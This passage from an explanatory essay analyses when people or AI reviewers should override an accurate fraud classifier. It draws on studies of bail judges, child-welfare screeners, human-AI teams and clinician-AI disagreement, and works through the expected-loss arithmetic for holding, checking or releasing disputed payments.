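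The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They didn't differ clearly in experience, gender or politics, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. They seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the other judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain other low-risk defendants.

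*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls this part of the evidence only suggestive because 62 judges is a small sample. The judges also had little chance to find anything like a notary's confirmation, since they generally made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted under five minutes. The study is therefore better evidence about people who override based on what is already in the file than about people who go and check.

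### Child-welfare staff who noticed wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study overrides of miscalculated risk scores. From August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a score from 1 to 20 for most families when deciding which reports to investigate, but the fault made some of the inputs wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the staff had seen.

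The staff often acted as if they had seen the correct score. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations tended to support their decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

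The staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, which staff could override only with a supervisor's approval. They overrode 34% of all such labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. Since the 34% includes the mistaken labels, they must have overridden correct ones somewhat less often than that, but the ratio between the two rates is still far below the 24.75 that the bank's reviewers need. The comparison is a little unfair to the staff, who were supposed to consider more than the score, so overriding a correct label wasn't necessarily a mistake.

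De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the staff could still look up the correct information in the family's records and had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers couldn't test this because they were studying past decisions. They also measured mistakes mainly against the recalculated score, which can itself be wrong about a family.

This may explain much of the difference from the bail study. The hotline staff had correct inputs that the tool had misread, like a reviewer who can see that the classifier got the wrong country code. The bail judges mostly disagreed with correctly calculated scores. People seem better at noticing incorrect inputs than at reweighing correct ones, but they don't always notice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate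 recommendations.

### People and AI working together

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They obtained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the two together did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

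The same researchers had found a similar loss in 2024, using almost entirely different studies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in that earlier analysis, combining a person with an AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was the stronger partner and reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no overall loss, but the new analysis, with later studies, shows one again.

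A reviewer working against a 99% classifier falls on the unfavorable side of that divide. But the averages cover very different tasks, so they don't rule out an arrangement that works well at a particular bank. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the job. This is only a correlation, but it fits a bank where the classifier labels payments and people make phone calls.

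Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured what people do when an AI contradicts them, using more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People mostly kept their first answer, rejecting the AI's wrong advice 80% of the time but also its correct advice 66% of the time.

When a second person settled the disagreement without having seen the AI's advice, they rejected 47% of the wrong advice and 29% of the correct advice. This arrangement was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets.

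Either pattern would cause too many errors at the bank. If its reviewers kept the reason-giving system's answer as often as those people kept their own, they would make about 1,340 errors per 10,000 payments. With the second person's rates, they would make about 640. The AIs in these datasets were wrong in about 38% of disagreements, so overriding them was far less risky than overriding a classifier that is wrong in 3.9%. People would probably defer more to a better system, but the bank's reviewers would have to defer much more than these people did.

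Telling people about a disagreement may not help much either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI's advice combined two kinds of input, and conflict between them was a useful sign of error, but showing participants the conflict didn't change their decisions. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), when five AIs split almost evenly, their advice didn't significantly improve people's accuracy.

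### Keeping a record of overrides

When a clinician says "This time I'm surer," Meehl advised checking how often that clinician had been right when saying so, and ignoring the claim if the record was worse than the formula's. To make the same check, the bank needs each reviewer to write down, before anyone knows the outcome, how confident she is and which fact persuaded her. It also needs records of the disputes in which she decided not to override, or it can't tell how many errors she missed.

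A record of overrides can show which kinds reduce errors. Suppose 60 of the reviewers' 92 overrides rested on a document or a phone call, and 57 of those were right. The other 32 rested on an impression of the customer, and 15 were right. Overall, the overrides prevent 72 errors and cause 20, but the bank would have 46 errors instead of 48 if reviewers stopped acting on impressions. It could also sort the overrides by stated confidence and find the level below which they cause more errors than they prevent.

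A few overrides are not enough to judge a reviewer by. If she has been right in 7 of 10, the 95% interval for her success rate runs from about 40% to 89%, so she may be doing harm. If she has been right in 70 of 100, it runs from 60% to 78%. Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases per judge on average and still found most individual estimates too imprecise to rely on. Judges' past performance did help predict their later performance, however. A judge whose earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points above it in later cases. A bank could reasonably use such records to decide who may override, if it pools enough cases.

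Some outcomes will be missing, as they were for detained defendants. If the bank blocks an honest payment, the customer may switch banks without reporting the mistake. The bank can follow up a random sample of blocked payments. It can also assign disputes to reviewers at random, so that no reviewer's record looks good only because she got easy cases.

### Reasoners who start from another AI's objection

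In most of these studies, people came up with their own reasons to disagree. The bank's reviewers get a reason from the other system in every dispute, and in 1,980 out of 2,060 disputes that reason supports the wrong answer. A reviewer who is easily swayed therefore has far more chances to go wrong than one who objects only when she notices something herself. But the narrative may name someone she can call, which the bail judges' reports did not do. The human studies therefore probably understate how well overrides work after a successful check, and may overstate how well they work after a persuasive narrative.

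The reasoner could also be an AI. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models judge restaurant recommendations from another AI, with or without an account of how it had checked them. The models rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations overall, however thorough the described checks were. But they also rejected many correct ones, and longer accounts made three of the five models more likely to reject recommendations. The models rejected between 30% and 96% of correct recommendations when given the most elaborate account and reviews that didn't identify the restaurant.

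That kind of suspicion does the bank fairly little harm, because rejecting the reason-giving system's answer just means keeping the classifier's label. If a model accepted 70% of the system's correct answers and none of its wrong ones, overriding the classifier whenever the model accepted would leave 44 errors. If it accepted only 4% of the correct ones, 97 errors would remain, still slightly better than never overriding. But Chen and colleagues always gave the models a review that exposed the flaw, and didn't test concealed errors. A payment record may contain nothing that contradicts a false story about a house.

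AI reasoners can also defer too much. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small language models a separate predictor to consult while sorting research papers by subject. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, gave the predictor's answer about 98% of the time. It did so even for a group of papers on which a simple lookup of related papers was right 81% of the time and the predictor 71%. In 83% of cases it made only one request, so it never checked a score designed to warn that the predictor might be wrong. These models are far weaker than current ones, and their instructions told them to consult the tools, so the 98% rate may not apply elsewhere. A reasoner like this would leave the bank with the classifier's 100 errors, however strong the evidence that the classifier was wrong.

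An AI reasoner is easier to test than a human one, because the bank can run it on thousands of old disputes with the outcomes hidden and count its catches and false alarms. Those counts apply only to the model and instructions the bank tested, and to narratives like those in the old disputes. If the bank changes either system, or thieves change their stories, the bank has to count again.

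## Acting, checking or waiting

The error counts so far give equal weight to wrongly blocked and wrongly released payments. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the team should always act on the more likely answer. When one is much worse than the other, the team can be right to act on the less likely answer without believing it.

### When to act on the less likely answer

Suppose the classifier labels another payment legitimate and the reason-giving system labels it fraud. With even prior odds and independent errors, the chance of fraud is 3.9%. Holding the payment costs $20 if it is legitimate and nothing if it is fraudulent. Releasing a fraudulent payment loses $5,000.

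| Action | Loss if legitimate (96.1%) | Loss if fraudulent (3.9%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | $0 | $5,000 | $194 |
| Hold | $20 | $0 | $19 |

The team should hold the payment, even though it is 96% confident that the payment is legitimate. Holding is better when the odds of fraud exceed the cost of holding a legitimate payment divided by the cost of releasing a fraudulent one. Here that ratio is 20/5,000, so holding is better if the chance of fraud is above about 0.4%, and the team puts that chance at 4%.

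In the house-deposit dispute, the odds are 24.75 to 1 in favour of fraud. Releasing the money without a check would be better only if blocking an honest deposit did more than 24.75 times as much damage as releasing a fraudulent one. If a theft would cost €42,000, blocking an honest deposit would have to cost over €1 million.

The decision to hold the other payment depends heavily on the assumption that, before either system answered, the payment was as likely to be fraudulent as not. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a million payments would produce 197,810 disputes like this one, and only 8 would involve fraud. Holding all the disputed payments would cost almost $4 million and save $40,000. At these costs, a hold is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud before either system answers is more than about 9%.

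People can also agree about the probabilities and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say they are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors can have good reason to trust a reliable algorithm's result without yet having good reason to act on it.

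Holm (2023) similarly argues, in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, that a more accurate AI would not settle a patient's value judgments. A patient may reject the treatment with the best odds because it would end an activity she loves. The bank's $20 figure is also a value judgment, and it may leave out what a delay costs the customer. At a 3.9% chance of fraud, holding a payment stops being worthwhile once the combined cost to the bank and the customer exceeds $202 per honest payment.

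### What a check is worth

A check is worth paying for only if its result could change what the team does. In the house deposit example, assuming both mistakes cost the same, the team blocks the payment if it doesn't call the notary, and has a 3.9% chance of being wrong. If it does call, at the error rates assumed earlier, it makes about 6 mistakes in 2,060 disputes, or 0.3%. The call is therefore worth up to about 3.6% of the cost of a mistake, which is $180 if a mistake costs $5,000.

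Some evidence is worth nothing by this measure. A convincing narrative with a likelihood ratio of 3 leaves the classifier 89% likely to be right, so the team would block the payment with or without it. The same is true of a colleague's opinion if she is right 90% of the time and her errors are independent of both systems'. If she thought the payment was honest, the classifier would still be 73% likely to be right. Her opinion could change the decision only if she were right more than 96.1% of the time, so she would help the team more by phoning the notary.

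A cheap, safe option also limits how much a check is worth. In the $20 and $5,000 case, the team can hold the payment at an expected cost of $19, so even a perfect check is worth at most $19. If checking cost $30, the team should hold the payment without checking.

The cost of a check includes any losses caused by the delay. If the notary's office is closed until Monday and the buyer will lose the house on Friday, the call could cost far more than $180. Waiting without checking makes sense only if useful information might arrive in the meantime, such as a customer's report that someone has stolen her login. But an advantage of a short hold is that the team can still release the money afterwards.

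### Deferring, overruling and second opinions

Doctors face a similar choice when an AI contradicts them. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. Pozzi and colleagues consider three procedures for such disagreements.

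The doctor could defer to the AI. Grote and Berens have suggested that this is reasonable when the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Deferring is also quick. Pozzi and colleagues object that people often exaggerate how accurate medical AI is. They add that the doctor may know things the AI doesn't, such as this patient's bad experience with blood thinners, and that she would struggle to explain a decision she had adopted from a machine. The objection about accuracy is weak against a classifier that the bank has tested on 10,000 of its own payments. The objection about what the AI doesn't know applies to the bank whenever someone has reached the notary.

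The doctor could instead overrule the AI. Much official guidance requires this option. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output. This keeps a person responsible and gives someone a chance to catch the AI's errors. But the guidance rarely specifies when to overrule, and the right to overrule is no evidence that doing so will help. Pozzi and colleagues mention the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, where a crash seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerised safety system. They found little research on patients harmed in this way, so there is better evidence of the risk from the bail judges, who mostly did worse than their algorithm.

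The remaining option is to get a second opinion. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" under which the AI gives the second opinion on a doctor's diagnosis. If the AI agrees with her, no further opinion is needed, but if it contradicts her, she must consult another doctor. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, whereas an AI can't respond to her reasons or answer for a mistake.

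Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with the doctor's diagnosis and then dies before they can discuss it. They think the doctor should not be allowed to simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. But his death does not change how likely his diagnosis is to be right. The example therefore supports the rule as a way of assigning responsibility, but gives no reason to think that the rule leads to more correct diagnoses.

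Berger and colleagues found that decisions were more accurate when a second person settled disagreements than with ordinary AI advice. But with the same error rates, the bank would be much worse off than if it always followed the classifier.

Pozzi and colleagues also raise practical problems. Treatment for a lung clot works only if it is prompt, and the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge that doctors might also look at the AI's diagnosis first and adjust their own to match. They suggest a system that responds only after the doctor has committed to a diagnosis. The bank could similarly hide the label until a reviewer has recorded her own view.

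Another objection is that the rule ignores cases where the doctor and the AI agree but are both wrong. Jongsma and Sand's *Agree to disagree* responds to the rule by arguing for a symmetrical burden of proof. To see how much this matters for the bank, suppose a perfect check costs $10. If the two systems' errors are independent, checking every disagreement costs about $260 per error found, and checking every agreement costs about $4,000. If the systems share 60 errors instead of 20, those figures become about $500 and $1,300. Disagreements are still the better place to look, but the bank should also check a random sample of agreements, because otherwise it can't tell how many errors the systems share.

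Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can suit every disagreement. The doctor and the AI may have different evidence, weigh it differently or prioritize different risks. In the paper's example, the AI's advice is meant to prevent another clot, while the doctor is trying to prevent bleeding. The doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither had recommended at first.

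That argument works well for treatments, which come in different doses and often have no single right answer. It is weaker for the payment, which is either fraudulent or not, although the team can still choose a middle course such as a one-hour hold. A protocol can also account for context. A rule to check whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks would lead to different actions for a house deposit and a grocery bill, and the bank could later find out how well the rule worked.

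### The case for choosing the more accurate system

The bank may eventually have to decide which system to rely on for all its payments. The obvious argument for the classifier is that it makes far fewer errors.

In medicine, Holm calls the corresponding position the Validation View. On this view, clinicians may use an AI without an explanation of each output if it has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests that drugs and devices must pass. Doctors already use some drugs this way. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise.

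Durán and Jongsma add that explaining a black box often leaves users with the same problem. If a second algorithm produces the explanation, users need a reason to trust that algorithm too, because the explanation itself isn't evidence that it describes the first algorithm correctly.

Holm himself thinks that validation is often not enough. In his example, an AI recommends a double mastectomy. The patient's doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate but not why it ranks this treatment above the others, so she can't make a properly informed choice. This is a strong objection where patients have a right to share in the decision, but Holm accepts that accuracy may be enough in other cases. His argument also doesn't show that patients would be healthier with a less accurate system.

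### The case for a system that people understand

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) argues that patients could be healthier with a less accurate system if it is *interpretable*, meaning that its users can understand how it works. An accurate system helps patients only if clinicians respond to it well, and they may not. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it do well, particularly if they are experts, have seen it make a mistake or can't see how it works. Doctors might therefore use a less accurate system they understand but ignore a more accurate one they don't.

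*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes several experiments in which accuracy was not enough. In one, by Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Others could revise their answers after seeing the output of an AI that was right 86% of the time, but they scored 53.9% because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the AI.

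Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task, apparently because they trusted the better system too much.

Behaviour like this could remove most of the classifier's advantage. Suppose the bank's reviewers are right 80% of the time without help, make errors independently of the classifier and keep their own answer in 72% of their disagreements with it. They would make about 1,470 errors per 10,000 payments. An interpretable system that was right 80% of the time would then be the better choice if its users caught more than about 27% of its errors and introduced no new ones.

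But the bank could tell its reviewers to follow the classifier. That would bring the total back down to 100 errors, and users of the interpretable system would have to catch more than 95% of its errors to do better. The argument for giving up accuracy is therefore much stronger when the difference in accuracy is small, or when users are free to ignore the system, as they usually are in medicine. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

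There is less evidence that explanations solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that explaining which features influenced an AI's answer has rarely improved people's decisions, but argues that these explanations also failed to help people understand the AI, so the experiments don't show what real understanding would do. A few explanations designed to make the AI's answer easier to check did reduce over-reliance. In a study by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only the answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so after it became less accurate.

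Buijsman thinks explanations could also improve decisions over time, because people can challenge faulty reasoning and developers can fix it. He admits that expecting developers to fix it may be partly wishful thinking, since they often have few ways to correct a system besides retraining it. He also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results in practice, outcomes give no reason to reject it. Hatherley and colleagues also concede that people often won't know in advance which system would help patients more.

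Their case applies only indirectly to the reason-giving system, because its narratives describe the payment, not how the system works. The bank might also avoid the choice. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models can often match black boxes, particularly on structured data with meaningful features. Payment records are that kind of data, so before giving up accuracy, the bank should find out how close an interpretable classifier could get to 99%.

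### Giving each system a different job

Buijsman proposes using opaque AI where nobody has to decide whether to overrule it. One system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to run, and doctors base the diagnosis on the results. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined the images independently, and a woman had further tests if either of them flagged a possible cancer. A health insurer lets an AI approve straightforward claims and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing its output.

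The insurer's arrangement would suit the bank well. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the classifier has the same error rate on fraudulent and honest payments, only about 1 in 100,000 of its "legitimate" labels is wrong, so the bank could release those payments automatically. Reviewers could investigate the roughly 11,000 payments per million that it flags, most of which would be honest. The reason-giving system could help by finding people for them to call. If the bank blocked a payment after review, it would give the customer a reason based on what the reviewer had found.

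The rule from the Swedish trial would be a poor choice at the same fraud rate, because holding every payment that either system flags would delay about a fifth of honest payments. Buijsman's examples show that the division of labour matters, but the best division depends on how common the problem is and how much a follow-up costs.

The two sides in the dispute over accuracy agree more than they seem to. Holm quotes supporters of validation who want evidence that an AI improves patients' health, which requires testing it together with the people who use it. The bank could run a similar test by randomly assigning payments to two arrangements, such as the classifier with restricted overrides and an interpretable system with unrestricted overrides. It would need nearly 8,000 payments in each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 1.5%. It should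 also compare the money lost, because the arrangement with more errors could still lose less money if most of them were $20 holds.
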